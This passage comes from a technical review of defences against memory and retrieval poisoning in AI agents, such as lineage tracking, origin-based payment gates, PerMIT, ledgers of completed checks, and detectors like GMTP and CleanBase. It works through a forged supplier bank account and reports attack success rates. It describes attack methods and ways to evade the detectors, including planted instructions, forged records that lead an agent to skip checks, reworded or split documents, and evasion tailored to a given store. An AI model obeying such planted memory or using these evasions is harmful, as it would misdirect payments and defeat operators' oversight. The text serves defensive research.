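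When the agent saves a new entry $c$, the software adds a link to it from every entry $p$ that was in the prompt. Each link has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly $p$ influenced $c$. The simplest method gives every link a weight of 1. Another uses a second language model to score the influence, which requires one extra call per write. A third derives the weights from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, but this only works if the operator can inspect the model's internals. The developers have published results for only the first two methods.

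The new entry's level is then

$$\mathrm{trust}(c)=\max_{p\in P_c}\;\mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\cdot \mathrm{trust}(p),$$

where $P_c$ is the set of entries linked to $c$ and $\tau$ is a threshold. The bracket is 1 if the link's weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. An entry thus takes the worst level among the entries that clearly influenced it. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the link from the attacker's web page to the agent's summary has a weight of 0.9. The page has level 3, so the summary gets level 3 as well, even though the agent wrote and signed it. By induction, an untrusted label survives any chain of summaries as long as every link in the chain exceeds the threshold.

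The read service wraps each retrieved entry in the prompt with markers that give its trust level. When the agent proposes a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate outside the model reads these markers and identifies which entries the payment details came from. The operator can set rules for individual details, such as allowing only a trusted bill or a new request from the user to determine who receives the money. If the account number comes from an untrusted entry, the gate can refuse the payment, ask the user, or remove the entry and let the agent try again. If a trusted entry gives a different account number, the gate can also substitute that one.

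For Harrow Paper, however, the gate would refuse payments to the genuine account as well as the false one. The March entry came from an e-mailed invoice, so *lineage* marks 4471 as external too. The firm can use the number only after someone has confirmed it and saved it on explicit instruction, which makes it a trusted entry. If the web page's claim then enters memory, the gate would allow payments to 4471 and refuse those to the false account.

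### Three attacks in a scripted test

*MemLineage* models three families of attack. In the first, based on AgentPoison, the attacker inserts entries without a registered key. In the second, based on MemoryGraft, the attacker delivers entries through a path the agent accepts, so the agent signs them. In the third, "sleeper-via-derivation", the attacker never writes an entry directly but places suggestive material in an outside source. The agent's own summaries carry that material into memory, where it lies dormant until a later request.

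| Defence | Entries without a registered key | Entries the agent signed | Material laundered through summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and Merkle log | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures, log and lineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The middle row is direct evidence against the claim that signatures eliminate poisoning. The table shows how the mechanisms work, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in practice. The tests used scripts for both the agent and the attacker, with no language model, so the result in each cell is the same on every run.

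When the developers ran the same nine cells once each with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack succeeded even without a defence. They attribute this to a harmless user question that gave the model no reason to carry out the stored instruction. In a more realistic test, the model summarised an outside document in one session and retrieved the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With lineage, neither took it, though the confidence intervals allow rates of up to 16% and 28%, respectively. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action under any defence.

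The most quoted result comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads during a task. The attacks succeeded in all six cases without lineage and in none with it. The six cases are banking tasks that combine three user requests with two attacks. To reach six of six, the developers made the agent treat records in tool results as trusted instructions and wrote the attack to look like such a record. With an ordinary agent and the benchmark's standard attack, only one of the six cases succeeded without a defence.

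AgentDojo also has no memory that persists between sessions, so the researchers had to supply the trust labels themselves, using the benchmark's correct answers as a stand-in for trusted bills. The experiment shows that the gate blocks bad payments when the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether lineage tracking would have produced the right labels.

The tests are more informative about how to respond to a blocked payment. With the vulnerable agent, refusing the payment stopped all six attacks, but the agent completed the user's task in only two cases, the same number as without a defence. Removing the untrusted text and trying again raised this to four, but the model kept proposing the same transfer, which resulted in 31 blocked calls. With the attacker's values replaced by trusted ones, the agent also completed four tasks, and only four calls were blocked.

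Checking individual details also keeps the agent more useful than a blanket rule does. In 13 scripted cases, a legitimate sensitive action took place near untrusted text. A gate that refused every sensitive action in that context blocked all 13 actions. The gate that checked each detail allowed nine of them and blocked the attacker's value in all 13 cases.

### Labels that fade over several summaries

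If no link to an entry exceeds the threshold, *MemLineage* gives the entry level 0, so it counts as trusted. An attacker can therefore get a poisoned entry trusted by making every link to it look weak. This may become easier as the chain of summaries gets longer.

To study this, the developers assumed that the model scoring the links becomes less confident at each step. At step $K$ the weight is

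$$w_K=0.9\times0.7^{K-1}.$$

Suppose the web page leads to a note in June, which feeds a monthly supplier summary, which feeds a quarterly one, and so on. The weights fall as follows:

| Step | Weight of the link | Label survives at $\tau=0.10$ | At $\tau=0.20$ | At $\tau=0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.309 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
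| 5 | 0.216 | Yes | Yes | No |

For chains of up to five steps, the developers recommend a threshold of at most 0.10, although the formula allows any threshold below 0.216. Their recommendation is lower because they tested only seven values (0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00), and 0.10 was the highest that worked. On this schedule, a threshold of 0.10 would preserve the label for seven steps, but this safety margin comes only from the spacing of the tested values. The schedule's 0.9 and 0.7 are also assumptions that no real model produced, so operators would have to measure how their own scoring models behave.

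Lowering the threshold doesn't help if the link is missing. In one scripted attack, the agent saved a note without declaring its source or retrieving anything just beforehand, so the software had nothing to link the note to. It classified the note as trusted and allowed the harmful action. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries without a recorded source. It stopped this attack but also blocked one of four harmless workflows, the one in which a user had saved an instruction directly.

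Giving every link a weight of 1 avoids the fading, provided the threshold is below 1. But anything the agent writes after reading a web page then becomes untrusted, even if the page had no influence on it. For entries that lead to payments, this is probably the better error to make, because a person can confirm a supplier's account in a few minutes.

### Binding authority to origin

Louck's design uses no weights, and the software assigns each entry an origin based on the channel it came through, never on its text. Content from the user or a trusted tool can authorise an action. The agent's own notes can inform an answer but can't authorise an action, and content from an untrusted source can't justify a sensitive action. A summary inherits the least trusted origin among its sources. The same rule applies to tool results, so if the agent passes an attacker's text to a trusted tool, the result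 counts as untrusted.

Before a payment, the gate takes these steps:

1. Identify the value that matters, here the account number.
2. Look for untrusted entries in the prompt that suggest this value. If there are none, allow the payment.
3. Count the independent trusted parties that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the payment.
4. Check for a new authorisation from the user for this payment. If there is one, mark it as used and allow the payment.
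5. Otherwise refuse.

For the account ending 9902, the two parties could be the firm's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. Ten web pages with the same number would not count. The parties must actually be independent. If a colleague copied the number into the register from the attacker's e-mail, the register adds no evidence. The user's authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once, so an attacker can't reuse it or change the account afterwards.

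Louck criticises *MemLineage* on the grounds that an attacker can break the links on which lineage depends. Louck supports this with a model in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a computer can check every state they can reach. In the model, a gate that relied on text or links reached an unsafe state, while one that relied on origin stayed safe in all 3,270 reachable states. That check covered three memory slots and at most two sessions, and required two confirming parties. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends the result to memories and histories of any size. Louck's other criticism, that *MemLineage* offers no way to act on legitimate information from untrusted sources, is weaker and not quite right, since its gate can pass the decision to the user.

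In this model, however, a paraphrase can change an entry's text and links but never its origin label, so the proof shows only that the gate is safe if the label survives each summary. To carry the label over in practice, the software has to track which untrusted texts were in the prompt when the agent wrote the note, and *MemLineage* needs the same information to draw its links. With all weights set to 1, the two designs would treat the June summary in much the same way. Step 2 raises a related difficulty, because the gate allows the payment if it fails to detect that the number came from an untrusted entry.

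Louck also compared the defences on eight language models, using tasks from 12 areas including finance and procurement. Laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against the existing types of defence but never against the origin-based gate, which let all legitimate actions through. The existing defences tested were Louck's own versions of each type, so the figures don't measure the published systems. The guarantees all assume correct origin labels, and a compromised tool that the operator trusts remains the main risk.

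### PerMIT and the confirmation gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps untrusted text away from the agent that plans and acts. A second model with no tool access reads the untrusted memory. The acting agent receives only handles, which are references to stored items that it can pass along but not read. To read an item or use it in a sensitive tool, the agent must pass a confirmation gate. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction to a person, a language model or both.

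They prove two properties. *Action integrity* means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool. The second property, *reasoning integrity*, concerns what the agent does before it gets to a tool. Take two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same user input, the same starting state and the same random choices, but with different untrusted content in memory. Then

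$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1)=\mathrm{DT}(\rho_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1)=\mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2),$$

where DT is the record of everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and Beh is everything the agent did. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only by changing something that appears at the gate. Jiang and colleagues checked the proofs for a single user in Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The result holds for runs of any length, but outsiders can so far obtain the Lean files only on request.

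The proofs assume that the software labels each source correctly, that nobody alters stored blocks, that the display is faithful and that whoever confirms a value can be trusted. Tags and a Merkle log can support the second assumption. The last assumption is the hard one to meet. If the clerk sees "9902, from a web page about Harrow Paper" and confirms it without calling the supplier, PerMIT has worked as designed and the money still goes to the attacker. Jiang and colleagues state explicitly that trust in their system means origin and authorisation, not truth.

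A confirmation also lasts longer in PerMIT than in Louck's design. PerMIT ties it to an exact value and a tool, but not to the purpose, time or other details of the call. Once the clerk has confirmed 9902 for the payment tool, the agent can use that account number in later payments without asking again, even for a different supplier. The user must also have typed or confirmed the amount, but PerMIT doesn't tie the amount to a particular account. A firm that uses PerMIT for payments should add a check that ties the account to the supplier and the amount.

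Jiang and colleagues found that none of the attacks succeeded in their tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark whose attacks plant an instruction in one session and trigger it in a later one. Language models made the decisions at the gate in these runs, including the agent's own model in one configuration. The result is good evidence about those models and attacks, but the theorems don't cover how well a model decides.

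PerMIT and Louck's design both treat whatever the user types as trusted. If the assistant mentions the new account in an answer and the clerk copies the number into his next request, both designs will treat the number as trusted even though it came from a poisoned entry.

### Forged records of completed checks

A false entry can also be about the agent's own past work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) describes FARMA, an attack that plants records of checks that never happened. The entries contain no command. In the Harrow Paper case, a planted entry might state that staff had already confirmed the new account by phone. The agent would retrieve it, mistake it for a record of its own work and skip the call.

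In FARMA, the attacker first adds a few forged entries, three by default, written in the style of the agent's own notes, and then adds more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The later entries make the forgeries more likely to be retrieved and defeat defences that look for outliers, because the forgeries become the majority. The attacker needs write access to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin, and labels the forged entries as coming from the agent. A write service that takes the source from its own records would label them as the plugin's, but the tag would be valid in either case.

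Without a defence, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials, across agents for health records, question answering and shopping. Karamchandani and colleagues propose SENTINEL, which filters entries when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. Four simple layers check for suspicious words, source labels, low trust scores and known patterns. A fifth adds up five weighted signs of forgery in the structure of the text. SENTINEL cut the success rate to as low as 0% and flagged none of 326 harmless records. Karamchandani and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows how the filter works.

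Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, ran that test. They gave a language model the list of signs and asked it to write forged notes that avoid them. Against both GPT models, its first attempt worked. Their main comparison used reworded forgeries in three tasks:

| Model | Successful attacks without a defence | With SENTINEL | With a ledger of completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
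| GPT-4o | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 294 of 300 | 297 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

Rahman and Kim conclude that more capable models are easier to deceive this way because they pick up the implication that the work is already done. Their evidence comes from only three models, all from 2024, so it is weak support for a general rule.

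Rahman and Kim also found that SENTINEL blocked 33–50% of legitimate operations, whereas Karamchandani and colleagues counted no false alarms. Their tests differed somewhat, since Rahman and Kim rebuilt only the fifth layer and worded some of their harmless records like audit logs, which resemble forgeries. An operator whose agent writes such logs should expect results closer to Rahman and Kim's.

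### Checking the claim against a ledger

The last column of the table comes from the defence Rahman and Kim propose. The software that carries out the agent's actions keeps a ledger of the safety steps that actually ran. Each record holds the action, its subject and a step number, and a keyed hash chain links it to the previous record. Neither the agent nor its plugins can write to this ledger. When the agent tries to skip a check, a separate program verifies the chain and looks for a matching record. If it finds none, it runs the check. The program doesn't use the attacker's note to decide whether the check took place, so the note's wording makes no difference.

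The ledger blocked no legitimate skips in any of the nine combinations of model and task, and a lookup takes microseconds. It also fails safely, because if an intruder deletes the latest records, the agent only repeats some checks.

The record's subject should include the account number. If the record reads only "phone confirmation, Harrow Paper", the agent would skip calling about the account ending 9902 in June because of the March call about the one ending 4471. The published format also has no field for the result, so a call in which the supplier denied the change would look the same as one in which she confirmed it. An expiry date would be useful too.

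Rahman and Kim point out that the defence protects only the decisions the operator has connected to it. It would stop a false claim that someone had checked the account number, but it wouldn't stop the web page from planting the number itself. They also tested always running the check, which stopped the attacks just as well but repeated work the agent had already done. For a firm that sees a few changed bank accounts a month, repeating the phone call takes little effort.

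### Sampling entries and taking a vote

The designs above depend on knowing an entry's source or the agent's past actions. The second component of Sharma's SMSR needs neither and accepts that some harmful entries will have valid tags. It tries to keep any single entry from deciding the answer:

1. Retrieve $m$ candidates with valid tags, more than the prompt needs.
2. Draw $k$ of them at random and let the model answer from those.
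3. Repeat this several times with new draws.
4. Have a second model, the judge, label each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
5. Return an answer with the most common label.

Suppose there are 20 candidates, one of them harmful, and each run uses five. The chance that a run avoids the harmful entry is

$$p=\binom{19}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5}=\frac{15}{20}=0.75.$$

With five runs, the attacker needs the harmful entry in at least three. Even if the model believes it every time, the chance of this is at most

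$$10\,(0.25)^3(0.75)^2+5\,(0.25)^4(0.75)+(0.25)^5\approx 0.104,$$

or 10.4%. In 450 trials, Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0%, with a confidence interval from 5.8% to 10.9%. In a separate test the attacker only asked questions and the agent saved the poison itself, so that it carried a valid tag. There the rate fell from 65.3% without a defence to 5.3%.

The vote has to count labels instead of comparing answers word for word. False answers tend to repeat the same claim, while honest answers vary in their wording, so two identical false answers can beat three honest ones. In one set of 15 scenarios, 93.3% of attacks succeeded when the vote compared exact text, and 13.3% when it counted labels.

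With three labels, five runs can also end in a tie, such as two malicious votes, two correct and one neither. The proof assumes that the attacker needs three votes, but the published algorithm doesn't specify how to break a tie. An operator should require three matching votes and otherwise return no answer.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of harmful entries grows or the store shrinks:

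| Harmful entries | Bound with 20 candidates | Measured | Bound with 10 genuine entries | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | – | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | – | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The operator therefore has to assume a limit on harmful entries in advance. Sharma suggests enforcing one by setting a quota for each user and rejecting near-duplicates. Keeping the bound at 10% takes about 19 candidates for each harmful entry, so the operator needs 57 candidates if an attacker gets three entries into memory.

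Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one, five for the answers and five for the judge. Sharma puts the cost at about a tenth of a US cent with a small model, and running the calls in parallel keeps the delay to about twice the normal time. The share of harmless questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%.

The judge is a bigger obstacle than the price because it can't label an answer about an invented company's expense limit as correct or malicious unless someone gives it the right answer. A system in real use doesn't have the right answer, and if it did, it could simply discard the malicious ones. A practical version would have to group answers that make the same claim and return the largest group.

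A simpler defence did no worse against a single harmful entry. It compares the model's answers with and without memory, and uses the one without memory if they differ. Sharma's version let 3.8% of attacks succeed, but it has no proven bound. It also can't help with a supplier's bank details, because the model can't provide them without memory.

Sampling has a similar weakness for the purchasing assistant. If only one of the 20 candidates contains Harrow Paper's genuine account number, that entry appears in just a quarter of the runs. Like the false number, the genuine one reaches a majority in at most 10.4% of cases, so the assistant would usually have no account number to offer. The method suits facts that many entries support, such as a policy that appears in several documents.

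## Statistical checks on what the store contains

Attackers write poisoned entries so that an agent will retrieve and act on them, which can leave traces in the wording or the vector. A statistical detector scores each entry's content and flags entries with unusual scores. It uses only what is in the store, so an operator can run it without lineage records or logs of who wrote or retrieved the entries, even on a store that somebody else filled.

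### Odd wording and long vectors

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each word given the words before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely words at every step. The score can expose attacks that swap words one at a time for whatever brings the document's vector closer to the target question, because the result is often a string that no person would write.

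An attacker can get past a perplexity filter more often by writing fluent text. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter on three question collections. For two attacks that swap words freely, the filter removed at least 99.6% of the retrieved attack documents. For AdvDecoding, which uses a language model to choose words that are both natural and close to the target, it removed between 21% and 62%. An attacker can also set a limit on the perplexity of the text. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) kept its attack documents below 100, while ordinary technical documentation scores about 50 to 80.

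The vector norm, $\|x\|=\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$, is the length of an entry's vector. Some retrievers rank entries by their dot product with the question's vector, $q\cdot x=\|q\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$, so an attacker can raise an entry's score by making its vector longer without bringing it closer to the question. A norm filter flags unusually long vectors. If the retriever uses cosine similarity, length doesn't affect the ranking, so the attacker has no reason to increase it. The filter is unreliable even with dot products. In Kim and colleagues' tests with DPR, a retriever that has separate models for questions and documents, it removed at most 13% of the poisoned documents.

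The broadest comparison gives little support to either filter. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against seven defences. On Natural Questions, neither filter changed any attack's success rate by more than four percentage points. This conflicts with the 99.6% above, since the 13 attacks include a version of PoisonedRAG that optimises its wording against the retriever. The retrievers differed, and the thresholds probably did too. Operators should therefore test a perplexity filter's threshold on their own documents before relying on a published figure.

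### Reading the retriever's gradients

GMTP, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, looks for unnatural words only where they matter to the search. It examines each retrieved document as follows:

1. Compute how strongly each word affects the similarity between the document and the question. The measure is the length of the gradient, $g_t=\|\nabla_{e_t}\mathrm{Sim}(q,d)\|$, where $e_t$ is the vector by which word $t$ enters the model.
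2. Keep up to ten words with the largest values, provided they are above the document's average.
3. Hide each of these words in turn and let a separate language model, BERT, estimate the probability of the original word from its surroundings.
4. Average the five lowest probabilities.
5. Discard the document if this average is below a threshold, set at a tenth of the average for known good documents.

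The average was below 0.1% for poisoned documents and between about 14% and 34% for other documents. With DPR, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents in every test, including those from AdvDecoding. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 80% to 3.5%.

GMTP needs the retriever's internal weights to compute gradients. A firm that buys its embeddings from an online service gets only the finished vectors, so it can't run step 1 on its own retriever. A perplexity check needs only a language model, and comparing vectors needs only an embedding model. GMTP also needs the question, so it can't scan a store in advance.

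GMTP also discards some good documents. On the MS MARCO collection with no attack under way, a standard score for ranking quality fell from 0.171 to between 0.114 and 0.132. Kim and colleagues observe that relevant documents can contain rare but important words, which are hard to predict once hidden. For example, BERT cannot predict the account number digits 4471 from the rest of the sentence, so GMTP might well reject the genuine Harrow Paper entry.

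The entry "Harrow Paper: new account, ending 9902" ranks highly because it is about Harrow Paper, and it contains no words added to fool the retriever. Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on false statements in ordinary prose, but they expect it to have trouble with them. They add that an attacker who writes this way can't be sure the retriever will return the text. That uncertainty gives some protection in a collection of millions of documents, but hardly any in a memory with one or two entries per supplier.

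### One detector, two collections

Other detectors compare an entry with the collection as a whole. One measures the distance from the collection's centre,

$$d(x)=1-\cos(e_x,\bar e),$$

where $e_x$ is the entry's vector and $\bar e$ is the average of all vectors. An entry that an attacker has aimed at one particular question may lie far from this average. Another detector looks for rare vocabulary by averaging $\ln(N/n_w)$ over the words of an entry, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_w$ the number that contain word $w$. In a collection of 100,000 documents, a word that appears in ten of them scores 9.2, and a word that appears in half of them scores 0.7.

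Thornton tried both on 67,941 posts from a computer security forum and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The planted documents covered topics such as bypassing a login. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of planted documents found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Wikipedia articles | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare vocabulary | 0.400 | 0.010 |
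| Distance from the centre | 0.182 | 0.014 |

Words like "bypass" and "injection" are unusual in an encyclopedia but common on a security forum, so the attack text blends in there. The false note about Harrow Paper would blend into the purchasing assistant's memory in the same way, because it uses the same words as hundreds of genuine notes about suppliers. An attacker who knows what a store contains can imitate it. In a small trial on a security vendor's documentation, none of three attacks written for other collections reached the search results, while all three written for that collection ranked first or second.

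The explanation is convincing, but the exact figures are weak. Thornton calls the detection results exploratory, and they come from only nine attacks per collection. They are also inconsistent. For the forum, he reports elsewhere that the vocabulary detector found two thirds of the planted documents with 68 false alarms. Even if there were only three planted documents, the F1 score would be about 0.05, five times the "best" score in the table. He gives the 68 alarms as a daily number, but they are 0.1% of the collection, so the number is correct only if the system checks every document once a day.

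Thornton mainly recommends changing the retriever rather than relying on detection. A hybrid retriever adds a keyword score to the vector score, so a document also has to share words with the question. His attack plants two documents that have to be retrieved together. Both reached the top five in 38% of 50 attacks on the forum with vectors alone, and in none with the hybrid retriever. When he optimised the documents for keywords too, both were retrieved in all 25 attempts.

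He nevertheless concludes that the hybrid makes attacks harder, because only 20% to 44% of those attempts fully succeeded, which also required the documents to stay out of most harmless searches. By that measure, the original attack on the vector-only retriever succeeded just 6% of the time. The attack designed for the hybrid did better, though it ran against a sample of only 2,000 documents, where reaching the top results is easier. The hybrid retriever is worth having against attackers who don't expect it.

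### Entries that contradict each other

If the memory holds both 4471 and 9902 for Harrow Paper, at least one is probably wrong or out of date. A detector can check for such conflicts without analyzing how either sentence is written.

ReliabilityRAG applies this idea to search results. The model answers the question from each retrieved document separately, and a second model marks which answers contradict each other. ReliabilityRAG then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring the more reliable ones. An attacker can exploit this by planting several documents that agree. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method from its published description and tested it on Natural Questions against a simple attack with five planted documents per question. The attack's success rate fell only from 95% to 85%, and each question took 163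 seconds instead of 8.

TrustRAG also uses what the model learned in training. It first removes suspiciously dense clusters from the search results, then has the model discard claims that conflict with that learned information. It was the most effective defence in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, cutting the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%. One of Jin and colleagues' results suggests that the second step can provide most of the protection. Against the simple attack, 87% of the documents left after filtering were still malicious, yet the attack succeeded only 2% of the time. Like the comparison of answers with and without memory, the second step can't help with facts the model didn't learn in training, such as a supplier's bank details.

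For the purchasing assistant, a contradiction between entries is still the most useful of these signals. Few suppliers change banks in a month, so a clerk can phone to check every conflict. If the agent has already retired the old entry as outdated, the check finds the conflict only if it also covers retired entries. It misses a false account number for a new supplier, because the memory contains nothing to contradict it.

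### CleanBase: looking for groups of similar documents

Attackers often plant several texts for the same question so that they outnumber the correct ones in the prompt. These texts tend to resemble each other, and CleanBase searches the whole store for such groups before anyone asks a question:

1. Compute a vector for each document and link the document to its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
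2. Take a random half of the links and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their similarities.
3. Delete every link whose similarity is not above $\tau=\mu+z\sigma$, with $z=2.5$.
4. Find all cliques, which are groups of at least three documents where each is linked to all the others.
5. Flag every document in a clique.

Suppose an attacker plants five texts claiming that Harrow Paper has moved to account 9902. Each is probably among the others' nearest neighbours, and their similarities exceed the threshold, so all five form a clique. Two genuine documents that resemble each other don't form one, because a clique needs at least three documents.

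Because the threshold is relative, CleanBase will usually flag something even in a clean store. If the similarities followed a normal distribution, about 0.6% of links would exceed $\mu+2.5\sigma$. For the 2.68 million documents of Natural Questions, that would be at least 83,000 links. Most don't complete a clique, but some do. Jin and colleagues support the assumption of a normal distribution with similarities between randomly chosen documents, but the threshold applies to similarities between nearest neighbours, which may be distributed differently.

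The tests of CleanBase covered nine attacks on six collections. On average, CleanBase wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless documents (1.6% in the Phantom tests). The table gives averages over the six collections.

| Attack | Planted documents missed | Attack success without a defence | With CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of plain injected instruction | 0–2.0% | 75–85% | 5–8% |
| GASLITEing (passages optimised to match many questions) | 0% | 74% | 0% |
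| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 5.7% | 53% | 8% |
| Phantom (activated by a trigger word) | 16.5% | 40% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised against the retriever | 34.2% | 58% | 30% |

With CleanBase, the success rate of PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever fell from 97% to 6% on HotpotQA. Part of that 6% is probably not due to the attack, because in the simplest attack the model still gave the attacker's answer to 6.3% of questions on average after CleanBase had removed every planted document.

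The optimised version of PoisonedRAG was much more effective against CleanBase on Natural Questions. CleanBase missed 72.6% of its documents, and the attack's success rate fell only from 91% to 73%. This version fits each document to the question separately, so the documents resemble one another less.

Two detectors that examine one document at a time did worse overall. Meta's PromptGuard wrongly flagged 27.9% of harmless documents on average. DataSentinel wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed at least 97% of the documents from Phantom and both versions of PoisonedRAG. CleanBase was also the fastest, taking one minute for 57,638 financial documents, while the other two took 13 and 614 minutes.

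These results depend on the embedding model. In the main tests, CleanBase used the same model as the retriever, Contriever-msmarco. When Jin and colleagues switched it to ANCE, it missed 92.6% of the basic PoisonedRAG documents on Natural Questions, up from 9.6%. An operator who changes the embedding model therefore has to retest the detector.

An attacker who knows about CleanBase can evade it in several ways. Rewording the planted documents with GPT-4o-mini raised the average share that CleanBase missed to 20%, and the attack then succeeded 20% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the system can optimise the documents to be close to the question but far from each other. CleanBase then missed 96% of them, and the attack succeeded 37.3% of the time, compared with 38.7% without CleanBase. The easiest way to evade CleanBase is to plant only two documents per question, since two can't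 form a clique.

Jin and colleagues reply that evasion weakens the attack, and their figures support this. On the financial documents, with no defence in place, cutting the planted texts from five to two lowered the success rate of basic PoisonedRAG from 42% to 29%. But the rate fell because the planted texts have to compete with correct ones, so in a memory with a single entry about Harrow Paper's account, one false note may be enough.

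### How many flags are real

A false positive rate of 1.9% sounds low, but what matters to the person who reviews the flags is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are real attacks. With $P$ planted documents, of which the detector finds a share $r$, and $N$ harmless ones, of which it flags a share $f$, this is

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{rP}{rP+fN}.$$

In the Natural Questions test of basic PoisonedRAG, CleanBase found 452 of the 500 poisoned documents ($P$), or 90.4%. It also flagged 1.8% of the 2,681,468 harmless documents, or about 48,300. Only 452 of the roughly 48,700 flagged documents were therefore poisoned, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. Reviewing every flagged document at one minute each would take about 800 hours.

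The same calculation for other collections, again with 500 planted documents in each, gives very different results:

| Collection | Harmless documents | False positive rate | Wrong flags | Planted documents found | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.1% | about 5 | 500 | 99% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.8% | about 460 | 478 | 51% |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.8% | about 48,300 | 452 | 0.9% |
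| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4.0% | about 209,000 | 495 | 0.2% |

CleanBase finds most of the planted documents in all four stores, but those documents make up almost 9% of the SciFact store and only about 0.01% of the HotpotQA store. A demonstration on a small collection can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it will be on a large one.

Even the Natural Questions figure is optimistic, because it assumes an attack on 100 questions at once. If an attacker plants five documents about one question and CleanBase finds all five, only about one flag in 10,000 is correct. For half of the flags in the original test to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.017%, roughly a hundredth of CleanBase's actual rate.

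The operator can reduce the work by reviewing cliques instead of single documents and, after one full review, checking only cliques that contain a new document. These steps avoid repeated review of the same harmless documents but don't change the detector's accuracy.

### What a wrong removal costs

CleanBase removes all flagged documents automatically, without human review. Jin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because large collections repeat the same knowledge in many places. Without an attack, the share of ordinary questions for which the retriever found at least one correct document fell only from 66.0% to 65.7% on average.

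Ordinary questions may rarely depend on the removed documents, so Jin and colleagues ran a second test. They drew 500 of the documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel had wrongly flagged and had a language model write a question about each. Removing the documents CleanBase flagged lowered the average answer score only from 83.4 to 82.8.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. PromptGuard flagged 35.9% of the harmless documents in Natural Questions and CleanBase flagged 1.8%, so PromptGuard had wrongly flagged nearly all the sampled documents. After CleanBase's removals, the retriever failed to find the source document for only about nine more of the 500 questions, so the test provides little evidence about what CleanBase itself removes.

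The answer score is also lenient, because it measures how similar the vectors of two answers are. After PromptGuard's removals, the retriever found the source document for only 1.4% of the Natural Questions sample, yet the score was 73.7. Other documents may have supplied some answers. But two sentences that give different account numbers for Harrow Paper would also have similar vectors, so such a score could miss the errors that matter in a payment.

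Redundancy also protects less than argued, because CleanBase flags whole groups of similar documents. If three similar documents state the same fact, it removes all three, and the fact stays in the store only if a differently worded document also contains it. Such groups can help defend against poisoning. When Zhang and colleagues expanded Natural Questions with correct texts close to the target questions, the success rate of basic PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%, then to 3% with a larger addition. Jin and colleagues did not test CleanBase on collections like these, where it might remove the texts that weaken the attack.

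The argument fails for a memory that stores each fact once. The purchasing assistant writes notes in a standard form, such as "Harrow Paper: pay to the account ending 4471" and "Harrow Packaging: pay to the account ending 3310". Notes worded this similarly could easily form cliques, although each contains a different fact. At a false positive rate of 1.9%, CleanBase would flag the entries for 95 of 5,000 suppliers, and deleting them would destroy the memory's only copies of those suppliers' bank details. The single false note about 9902 might not be among them. In such a store, flagged entries should be quarantined and reviewed, never deleted automatically.

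### Can a content filter come with a guarantee?

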